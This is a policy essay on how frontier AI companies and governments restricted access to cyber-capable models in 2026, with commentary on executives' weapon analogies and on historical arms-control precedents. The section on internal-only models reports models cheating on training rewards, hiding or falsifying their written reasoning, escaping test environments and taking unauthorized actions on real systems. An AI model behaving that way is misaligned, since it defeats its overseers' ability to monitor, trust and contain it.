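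In April, OpenAI set a goal of admitting thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it is unclear how many it has admitted since. Participants include US Bank and the security companies SpecterOps and Zscaler. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to government testers at CAISI in the US and AISI in the UK.

### The case for admitting many defenders

OpenAI argued that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted clear, objective criteria that a small organisation could meet as well as a large one. This addresses the complaint of the maintainers who received Mythos Preview's bug reports but could not use the model, because a volunteer can at least apply for access under OpenAI's system.

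OpenAI also expected many capable models, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon. If attackers will have such tools anyway, there is little reason to make defenders wait for them. The company considered the safeguards on its public models good enough for broad release, and thought only the versions that refuse fewer requests needed tighter control.

To show that defenders make good use of AI, OpenAI reported that its scanning product, Codex Security, had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. This figure isn't comparable with the 97 open-source patches Anthropic knew of in May, because Anthropic's count covers only its own reports to open-source projects. OpenAI's whole programme also depends on identity checks keeping attackers out, and the figure doesn't measure whether they do.

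### What an identity check can miss

Forged or borrowed documents can get past an automated identity check, and a criminal can pay someone with a clean record to sign up. Even a perfect check confirms only who the applicant is. An intelligence service can place its hackers in jobs at legitimate security companies, where they would pass every identity check and most checks on why they want access.

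Attackers can also steal the account of someone who passed the checks honestly. Unauthorised users got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, even though Anthropic had only about 50 organisations to monitor. Thousands of accounts give thieves far more targets. OpenAI's monitoring might detect a sudden change in behaviour, but the routine work of a professional who tests other people's networks looks much like an intrusion.

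Monitoring also reduces privacy. A bank searching its own software for flaws produces a list of ways to break into the bank, and it may not want OpenAI to hold a copy. US bank regulators had the same worry about their examiners' files. OpenAI restricts customers who don't let it keep any data, so some of the most careful defenders may have to choose between confidentiality and the best model.

Independent researchers can join the basic tier as individuals, so the worry about excluding them applies mainly to the higher tiers. Applicants to those tiers have to show that they are legitimate defenders, which is easier for someone with an employer and a job title than for a hobbyist who publishes under a pseudonym.

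False identities and stolen accounts matter more when the restricted model is far more capable than those available without verification. A criminal has little reason to forge a passport for a model that is barely better than a free one. But when the restricted model is months ahead at writing exploits, as Mythos Preview was, admitting a single malicious user could do real damage. Verification works well for the lower tiers but is a weak basis for giving people access to the most dangerous tools. OpenAI's later releases suggest that it came to a similar view.

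### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Director's office and the White House science policy office had asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 at launch. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, as the June order against Anthropic had come three days after Fable 5 went public.

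OpenAI agreed, and opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on 26 June, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. The Commerce Department let approved US organisations regain access to Mythos 5 the same day. OpenAI's limit covered all three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the flagship and the strongest; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. Security concerns about Sol therefore also delayed Terra, which performs about as well as GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI already had.

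Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. OpenAI wrote only that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", in a statement reproduced in MLex's *OpenAI announces 'limited preview' of GPT-5.6 at White House's request* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that customers needed US government clearance before getting access. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) describes case-by-case approval on unclear criteria. Most of the reporting supports the view that officials could turn a customer down.

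The administration was still building its framework for testing new models, and reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before hostile governments and criminals could use this one. OpenAI, which had been showing officials the model for about a month, complied but made clear that it preferred to release models differently. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) repeated the company's belief in broad access and announced that a general release would follow.

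The limited release of GPT 5.6 lasted only 13 days. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced a general launch for 9 July, as Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

The main reported change in those 13 days was that the government finished its tests. OpenAI had spent several weeks attacking and strengthening the safeguards before the preview began, while Anthropic had to train a new classifier before Fable 5 could return.

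Thirteen days was also too short to help defenders much, since serious open-source flaws were taking about two weeks to patch. The delay made sense as time for testing, but CAISI could have run the same tests before launch without the government approving a list of customers. OpenAI pointed out that it and the government lacked the release standards that Trump's executive order had called for, which probably explains some of the improvisation.

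### Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

In April, OpenAI expected versions of its existing safeguards to be enough for its next, more powerful models. By August it was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra in early September, a month after pausing it under its safety rules.

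Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical, the top level of its scale for cyber risk. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) explains that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive uses and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages through Daybreak, its programme for defenders. Anthropic had similarly split its model into Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In both cases, the public version has the same underlying skill as the restricted one but uses filters to block it, so a good enough jailbreak could restore much of it.

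OpenAI put money into restricted access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion on 3 September for subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships to protect essential services in the US and abroad. Some of this is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so the sum isn't comparable with a cash grant. For a small water company with no security staff, the training and support may be worth more than the discount.

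GPT-6 Cyber followed on 5 November. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model finds exploitable vulnerabilities, confirms that they are real and develops fixes, and is trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets for a test. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could make attacks much more powerful in the wrong hands.

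The company that had objected to deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was choosing customers for its most capable hacking tool, much as Anthropic had in April. In October, Anthropic had moved the other way by merging Glasswing into a programme that takes applications. Both companies now run tiered systems that give a small group the most access.

### Google's phased release of Gemini 4 Argon

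Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model at the time, on 30 September and gave it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Google said it restricted access to keep hackers from misusing the model. Koray Kavukçuoğlu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google also gave the US government early access, which it described as voluntary.

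Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google had named the next groups to get access: paying customers who connect their own software to the model, and subscribers to AI Ultra, a paid plan. Google gave no date for a general launch. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that access would widen once Google was satisfied that the model was robust enough.

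Extending access from the first group to the second is a big change, because Google vetted the cybersecurity experts, whereas a subscriber mainly has to pay. A payment record may help investigators after an attack, but Google can learn little from it about what the customer intends, so once subscribers have access, the protection has to come from the safeguards.

In October Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers outside testing, account monitoring after launch and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. It also describes a trusted access scheme called the Fairwind Program. By early December Gemini 4 was among the strongest models open to the public, so the restricted stage seems to have lasted two months at most. That is longer than the 13 days for GPT-5.6, but still a short time to fix old software.

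### Anthropic's pause in November

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause had already delayed some launches. Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

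Amodei described two other delays in the same essay. Anthropic had limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. It had also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson's article presents the six weeks as a delay to a public release, but Lotz (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that they apply to pretraining. Lotz also reports that Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The release pause depends on the classifiers and has no set length.

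In June, according to Anthropic, government testers had called Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both judgements can be right, because a filter that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one, even if it works just as well. Suppose a filter misses one harmful request in a hundred. The misses do little damage if the model can write only crude attacks, but a single miss may do serious damage if the model can write a working attack on a payment system.

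Amodei called such delays costly, but investors didn't seem alarmed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. The company had gone public on 19 November after raising $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A one-day rise is weak evidence about the long-term cost, but it suggests that a company can hold back a model without its share price falling immediately.

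The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had defended the decision on Mythos Preview as thezvi, is more critical in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but considers even its best safety practices "woefully inadequate". He objects to the strategy of staying in the lead so that rivals copy Anthropic's good habits, because they also copy its speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but argues that Anthropic's record still justifies the approach.

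### Models that stay inside the company

Six days before Amodei's essay, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. There was also discussion of keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

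The employees mostly feared what the models might do on their own. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around a safety barrier. Developers also check models by reading the reasoning the models write out before acting. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

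The sources are anonymous, "many" is imprecise, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Still, these people have seen models that outsiders haven't, and events over the summer support some of what they said. Johnson writes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal testing environments, and that some broke into real systems while trying to complete a task.

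Keeping a model inside the company prevents some kinds of harm. Criminals can't open an account or look for a jailbreak, and rivals can't copy the model's abilities by collecting its answers, though thieves may still try to steal the weights. But keeping the model internal doesn't help if the danger comes from the model's own actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations of pre-release models after three incidents it disclosed in July, and briefly paused its own tests too. The public had no access to any of those models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

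An internal model also gives its owner an advantage that nobody else can match or easily inspect. Anthropic's Model 2 is the clearest example so far. In August the company reported that staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, AI agent work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release Model 2. Model 2 improved on Mythos 5 by less than Mythos had improved on Opus 4.6. Even so, the analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic alone kept going internally while others slowed down, it would most likely be first to build AGI, meaning AI as capable as people across most work.

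The size of this advantage depends on how much a model speeds up work on its successor. Google's October report on Argon found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though the models were automating parts of it. Google was assessing its own work, and the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep inside may speed up research more.

Outsiders can still benefit from a model they can't use themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and anyone can now use the result. Mills describes a proposal for companies to routinely keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products based on them in business, science and mathematics. Each company would then decide which problems its model works on, and could learn of security flaws in a rival's or a government's software before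 the owner did.

Anthropic has accepted some limits on this power. It has given the outside evaluators METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to an employee's. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Two weeks is a small concession when, by Amodei's estimate, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These measures are also voluntary, and Amodei wants the law to require testing by government agencies or organisations they license.

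The case for internal use is strongest for skills that few defenders need, such as designing a pathogen. It is much weaker for software, because the people who maintain a hospital's systems can't use a model that the company keeps internal, and they may need it once a rival releases a similar one.

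## Jamie Dimon's ballistic-missile comparison and the replies to it

On 15 July 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, told a defence conference that "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos, basically". His bank had been using Mythos, Anthropic's AI model, since April. He called its risks a "real issue" but thought the US government was handling them, according to Reuters' *JPMorgan CEO Dimon says Anthropic’s Mythos AI risks are a ‘real issue’* (2026). Two weeks before he spoke, Anthropic had restored public access to Fable 5, the version of Mythos with cyber safeguards.

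Dimon was speaking at the Pennsylvania Defense and Innovation Summit, which Senator Dave McCormick hosted at the US Army War College. McCormick announced $10 billion of investments there and championed a $1.5 trillion defence budget, according to his office's *$10B in investments, the evolving nature of war* (2026). President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also attended, so missiles were an obvious comparison. According to FStech's *Jamie Dimon likens Claude Mythos risks to giving civilians ‘ballistic missiles’*, Dimon said the government had limited Mythos to make sure the model was under control "when we roll out this stuff", not to keep small banks out, which suggests he expected a wider release at some point.

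Dimon had called the model a weapon before Anthropic announced it. In an interview recorded on 30 March, *Jamie Dimon talks Trump, AI and America's future on The Axios Show* (2026), he said that its makers had meant it for defence, but called it "a weapon that could be used to attack". By Anthropic's account he was wrong about the purpose, because the hacking skill was a by-product. When the interviewer asked about AI escaping human control and destroying humanity, Dimon said he had no fear of that "yet". He worried about what people would do with AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he thought it made a large cyberattack more likely.

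### The remark as an argument

Spelled out, the comparison makes an argument in four steps:

1. Mythos gives one person a power that only states used to have.
2. A public release gives that power to everyone.
3. Societies don't let individuals hold such powers.
4. So someone must control access to Mythos.

The claim about state power is partly right. Mythos Preview let engineers with no security training get a working exploit overnight, but the company network it took over in AISI's tests was simulated and undefended. Criminal gangs were breaking into weakly defended businesses long before Mythos. A state's hackers also have intelligence about their targets, protection from arrest and the patience to stay hidden in a network for months, and a model supplies little of that. Pringle (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon says using AI for protection is like ‘buying a fire* that North Korean agents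 stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October, and that the company confirmed this. Having access to Mythos is more like having a gang's best programmer than having a missile force. Giving out that access is still serious, because many people who would like to run such a gang can't recruit a programmer that good.

A missile destroys whatever it hits, while an exploit works only on machines that have the flaw it targets, and only until their owners install a patch. But an attacker can use the same exploit on thousands of machines, whereas a missile can be used only once.

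In July the public could not get Mythos 5, which was open only to organisations on a government-approved list, so Dimon's claim about public release did not describe the situation at the time. Individuals had Fable 5, with its cyber filters. Dimon's words make sense only as a warning about releasing the model without those filters, and Econdash's *Jamie Dimon says broad access to Mythos would be like giving 'ballistic* presents them that way. The same article notes that the government had judged that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed. A bypass that restored everything Mythos 5 could do would make the claim true, but the narrow one that Amazon reported in June fell far short of that.

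Societies keep missiles from individuals, but Mythos, unlike a missile, can help a small bank protect itself. Quartz (2026) reports that JPMorgan used it to stress-test its own systems and shared what it learned with suppliers and other banks. In May, Dimon had hundreds of employees working full time on strengthening those systems. According to Banking Dive, he also said that month that Anthropic had done the right thing by informing the government and setting up Glasswing, and that other banks should have access too, which he would be unlikely to say about missiles.

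The case for controlling AI models doesn't depend on the missile comparison. Control is justified if a model adds a good deal of risk in the wrong hands and checks on users reduce that risk, which is also why quarrying companies need a licence to buy explosives. But "controlled" could mean anything from filters on a public model to the June order that shut down both models for everyone. The facts in July supported vetting the users of Mythos 5 and keeping good filters on Fable 5, and both measures were already in place when Dimon spoke.

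Dimon's missile comparison fits biology better than software. A biological weapon is an actual weapon, and defenders can't fix people's vulnerability to it with an update, as they can with a browser. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates wrote in January that a non-government group using open-source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon was now a greater risk than a natural pandemic.

### What JPMorgan stood to gain

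Restricted access gave JPMorgan an advantage, because many of its foreign competitors still lacked the model in July. The bank also had reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. 赵 reported in *戴蒙警告：向公众开放Mythos如同"将弹道导弹交给个人* that Trump called Dimon perhaps the country's greatest banker in decades at the summit, although he was suing Dimon and the bank for at least $5 billion. The bank had promised to direct $1.5 trillion over ten years to industries that strengthen US security and the economy. Dimon later interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the company's presentation to investors before its share sale, according to *Anthropic IPO roadshow*.

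These ties are a reason to check Dimon's claims, most of which can be checked against public tests, but they don't make him wrong. Criminals attack JPMorgan constantly, so it has an honest reason to fear better hacking tools, and his call for other banks to have Mythos went against JPMorgan's advantage over them.

Other executives had comparisons of their own, and each also had something to gain.

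| Speaker | Date in 2026 | Comparison | Policy it supports | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January | Selling AI chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea | Export controls on chips | Chinese developers compete with Anthropic |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | April | Comparing AI to nuclear weapons is "lunacy" | Selling chips to China | Nvidia makes and sells the chips |
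| Sam Altman, OpenAI | After the Mythos launch | Anthropic is selling bomb shelters | Wider access for defenders | OpenAI competes with Anthropic for customers |
| Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan | July | Mythos gives individuals ballistic missiles | Controlled access | JPMorgan had Mythos and many rivals didn't |
| Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan | November | Using AI for defence is like buying a fire extinguisher from arsonists | Making AI companies bear more of the cost of defence | JPMorgan pays for its own defence |

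### Chips for China and nuclear weapons for North Korea

Amodei made his comparison at the World Economic Forum in Davos, three months before the Mythos announcement. *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy* (2026) quotes him saying that shipping the chips would be "a big mistake" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Huang, whose company Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips, responded in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released on 15 April. Discussing whether to sell AI chips to China, he called the comparison illogical and "a lousy analogy".

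Amodei's comparison concerned a foreign government getting parts for building models, whereas Dimon's concerned private individuals getting access to a finished model. The two comparisons support different policies, so someone could easily accept one and reject the other. Chip controls don't stop an American criminal with an account, and a government that trains its own model isn't affected by checks on customers' identities.

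Huang is right that a chip is not a bomb. Chips have many ordinary uses, and training a dangerous model takes thousands of them, along with power and skilled researchers. Scholars have made more careful objections to nuclear analogies than his. But a flaw in the analogy doesn't show that selling the chips is wise, and Amodei has an argument that doesn't depend on North Korea. According to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*, he estimated in May that other AI companies were about three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models six to twelve months behind, which left defenders roughly that long to fix their software. If having fewer chips slowed Chinese developers, defenders would have more time.

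A supporter of chip sales has to dispute that estimate, doubt that the controls would slow China much, or argue that the sales bring benefits that outweigh the lost time. Calling the comparison lunacy does none of these. Amodei would have been clearer if he had left out the comparison to nuclear weapons, because it leads listeners to argue about whether AI is like a nuclear weapon instead of how many months the controls would delay China.

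### The charge of fear-based marketing

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, compared Anthropic's handling of Mythos to selling bomb shelters. In this comparison, a company builds a bomb, frightens people with it, and then charges them for protection.

Altman has also made frightening claims about AI. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recalls a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has also likened the work on superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He can't object to weapons comparisons in general, so his complaint has to be that Anthropic used this one to sell something.

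Anthropic did have something to sell. On 5 May, Fortune (2026) described its new products and joint venture as perhaps the most aggressive push by any AI company into financial services. Amodei and Dimon appeared on stage together that day, and the moderator asked whether the "freakout" over AI-enabled attacks was justified. Dimon replied that cyber had been his bank's biggest risk for years, and Amodei called the risks "very real" (separate report, Fortune, 2026). A bank that believes both men has a good reason to buy the best defensive model available, which in May was Anthropic's.

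A seller can profit from a real danger, though. Amodei said in May that Mythos had found almost 300 vulnerabilities in Firefox, compared with about 30 for the previous model. The published figures are 271 and 22, so he rounded both up but described a smaller proportional increase than the records show. AISI's tests also confirmed that the model could carry out attacks that earlier ones couldn't. The charge is stronger against Anthropic's totals of flaws found, which relied partly on the model's own severity ratings.

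If warning people about a model while selling it to defenders is fear-based marketing, OpenAI does it too. By November, the company was withholding GPT-6 Cyber from the public as too risky while selling defenders discounted access to its models.

It is unclear how much such comparisons move public opinion. InvestmentNews' *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* (2026), an article about a different subject, still quoted Dimon's phrase three weeks later, but repetition in the trade press is not evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

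### The fire extinguisher and the arsonists

By the autumn Dimon was criticizing the companies that made the models. In the profile that accompanies the roadshow interview, he says Mythos had increased cyber risk tenfold. The profile gives no method for that figure, so it is best read as an expression of his alarm. At an event in November, he compared using frontier AI for protection to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists".

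The line comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, so its exact wording is less certain than that of the missile remark. *纵火者来卖灭火器！银行业怒斥AI巨头* (董, 2026) summarises the newspaper's report of 6 December. Dimon spoke a few days after a serious system failure affected JPMorgan's retail customers. The heads of two other large banks said privately that they also resented paying AI companies to repair weaknesses that AI had exposed. One chief executive had moved almost all of the bank's AI work to cheaper models, but still had to pay for a frontier model to deal with those weaknesses. An executive at a large US bank expected the upgrades to cost more than the bank would save through AI.

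Dimon and Altman both accuse a company of selling protection from its own product, but only Dimon's accusation requires the danger to be real. Altman's bomb-shelter salesman does well even if no bomb ever falls, whereas arson requires a real fire. Dimon therefore can't call the AI companies arsonists and also believe they are exaggerating.

The arson comparison isn't quite accurate either, because programmers at other companies wrote the flaws, some of them decades ago, and banks put off replacing old systems for years. AI companies made the flaws much cheaper to find. Amodei defended his company by saying that it had done things that were "pro-safety and commercially costly", such as holding back Mythos so that defenders could prepare. That is a good answer to the charge of handing criminals a weapon, but a weaker one to the complaint about cost, because banks have to pay for the repairs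 however carefully Anthropic chooses its customers, and Amodei concedes that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The obvious remedy would be for AI companies to pay for more of the defence. Anthropic's usage credits and OpenAI's subsidies already cover a little of it, but both encourage defenders to depend on the company's own models. Gates thinks that dependence is coming anyway. At an Axios conference in San Francisco around the start of December, he said he would be "stunned" if any week in the next several years passed without a cyber event big enough to make the news. He expects AI to take over monitoring for attacks, and argued that switching it off would shut down hospitals and cyber defences, a consequence that dismantling missiles would not have.

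### Dimon's alliance of chief executives

Dimon also tried to organise the companies that would face these attacks. In February, before Mythos, JPMorgan became one of nine founding members of the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, along with AT&T, Mastercard and several energy companies. Utility Dive reports that some companies running essential services had lost faith in the federal government's ability and willingness to help them.

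In July, the month of the missile remark, the alliance began approaching more than 40 companies, according to Private Banker International, and Dimon contacted chief executives personally. Recent cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states had made the effort more urgent. FStech's *JPMorgan chief ‘scouting CEOs for cross-sector AI group’* reports that the organisers wanted companies to agree on AI's risks and the guardrails it needed, and then take those views to the Trump administration.

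The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced that by 29 September it had nearly fifty members in six sectors, with Dimon as its chair. The heads of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had joined, but its list of technology members did not include Anthropic or OpenAI. Huang, who thought comparing AI to nuclear weapons was lunacy, now belonged to a group led by Dimon, who had compared it to missiles. The two can work together because the alliance's published aims don't depend on either view. The aims include fixing vulnerabilities, making open-source code safer, recovering faster from attacks and helping organisations adopt AI securely, but they don't include keeping models away from the public.

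In November the alliance added six more sectors, including healthcare and food, and published guidance for chief executives on AI-driven attacks. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) warned in its announcement that repairs could interrupt services, and recommended careful testing and gradual rollouts. Bailey had told British MPs much the same in July. The advice was also relevant to the chairman's own bank, which had just had a serious failure.

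JPMorgan joined a second group, the AI Deployer Council, on 19 November. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that the council's seven members, including General Motors, Pfizer and United Airlines, want businesses that use AI to have more say in the rules. John Bailey, an adviser to the council, complained that AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models. He also warned that suddenly shutting off a model with a "kill switch" could create new dangers for companies that had built the model into critical systems.

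That concern is in tension with Dimon's praise for the government in July, a month after it had caused exactly such a shutdown. The two positions are compatible if officials decide who may use a model before its release and avoid withdrawing it abruptly afterwards. Companies with a seat on the council would prefer this approach, since they bear the cost of a shutdown. But the checks before release would then have to catch most problems.

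### Spencer Ackerman's case for nationalisation

Countries generally don't let banks or software companies control ballistic missiles either. If Mythos were one, the comparison would be as much a reason to oppose Anthropic's ownership of the model and JPMorgan's access to it as to oppose public release. The journalist Ackerman (2026) draws this conclusion about ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left in the hands of oligarchs.

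Ackerman relies partly on what AI researchers say. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon had quit the company and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ackerman thinks it is nihilistic to keep building something you believe might end humanity. He also objects to a bill that Anthropic was promoting, under which regulators would block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to hurt up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms lawful, but it's reasonable to ask why a company should help set the threshold.

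Ackerman also responds to Coxon's insistence that such predictions were no marketing stunt. He says the public can't tell, because it can't see inside the laboratories. The technology may be an extinction machine, a fraud that inflates share prices before the companies go public, or both. This is a better argument for inspection than for nationalisation. Outside testers with full access could settle much of the question while the companies stayed private, and AISI has already settled part of it for hacking.

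Nationalisation would stop companies from profiting by frightening customers, which neither Dimon nor Altman proposed to do. It would also give the most capable hacking tools to an administration that a federal judge had found to have retaliated against Anthropic for criticism. The government would still have to decide which hospitals, banks and volunteer maintainers could use the models, and an American takeover would not restrict access to a Chinese model that anyone can download.

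## What nuclear, missile and encryption controls teach about AI

Since 1945, governments have tried to stop dangerous technology from spreading, with mixed results. Jamie Dimon compared Mythos to a ballistic missile, and others have compared AI to nuclear weapons, so it helps to know how countries controlled those weapons and how well the controls worked. American limits on encryption in the 1990s and a 2013 rule on hacking tools are less famous, but they dealt with software and are in some ways closer to AI.

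### Nuclear weapons and the inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons but obliged them to negotiate on disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return got a right to civilian nuclear technology.

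The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that promise by keeping accounts. A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors visit, measure the material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant's records show 50 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find 40, the country has to explain the missing 10 kilograms, which by that measure is enough for a bomb. This works because enriching uranium or making plutonium takes a large industrial plant, and both leave traces that inspectors can detect.

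In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since many countries relied on American protection or thought a bomb wasn't worth building. Still, South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991, and dozens of countries that could probably build a bomb have not.

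India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the IAEA learned how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge designs and parts to Libya, Iran and North Korea, so the know-how spread even though fissile material was scarce. In 2025 Israel and the US bombed Iranian nuclear sites. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* uses the strikes to illustrate how much even a country's first, crude bomb matters to others.

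In 1946, long before the NPT, the US proposed the more ambitious Baruch Plan, under which an international body would own or control all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed completely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, several of which discuss this failure. One concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. On that account, the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb.

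The same problem would arise with any agreement that let American companies keep the strongest models while everyone else promised to do without them. China has little reason to accept that, and even the euro area's finance ministers objected when their banks could not get access to Mythos. The NPT at least offered the countries without weapons something in exchange.

### Missiles and the sellers who stayed outside

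The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 as an agreement among seven industrial democracies and now has 35 members. It is not a treaty, and it has no inspectors or penalties. Members agree on a list of goods, and each enforces it through its own export licences. They normally refuse to export any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The weight is roughly that of a simple nuclear warhead, and the distance is the shortest at which one would be strategically useful.

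The regime made missiles slower and more expensive to develop. In the early 1990s, Argentina gave up its Condor II missile, which it had worked on with Egypt and Iraq, partly because of American pressure. But North Korea never joined, and its sales of missiles and missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and others offset much of the members' restraint.

The thresholds also became outdated. The rule covers large drones because they can work like cruise missiles, but by 2020 China, which isn't a member, was selling armed drones to countries the US had turned down. The US then announced it would treat slower large drones more leniently. Any numerical limit on AI, such as one based on the computing power used in training, faces the same pressure once a foreign competitor ignores it.

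Practical barriers have also always done more than the regime to keep individuals from owning ballistic missiles. A missile is huge, expensive and hard to hide, and few people could build or launch one. The Houthi movement in Yemen has ballistic missiles largely because Iran helped. So even if Dimon was right that Mythos gives individuals missiles, missile policy offers little guidance, because it has only had to deal with states and those they supply.

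### Encryption as a weapon of war

In the early 1990s, the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and artillery, because it wanted to be able to read foreign communications. American companies could easily get export permission only for programs that used short keys, usually of 40 bits.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. The 128-bit keys that the same companies sold at home had 2⁸⁸ times as many. In 1995 a French researcher using many idle computers tried one 40-bit key after another and found the right one in eight days. Foreign customers could see they were getting weaker encryption, and other suppliers were willing to sell them something stronger. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the US.

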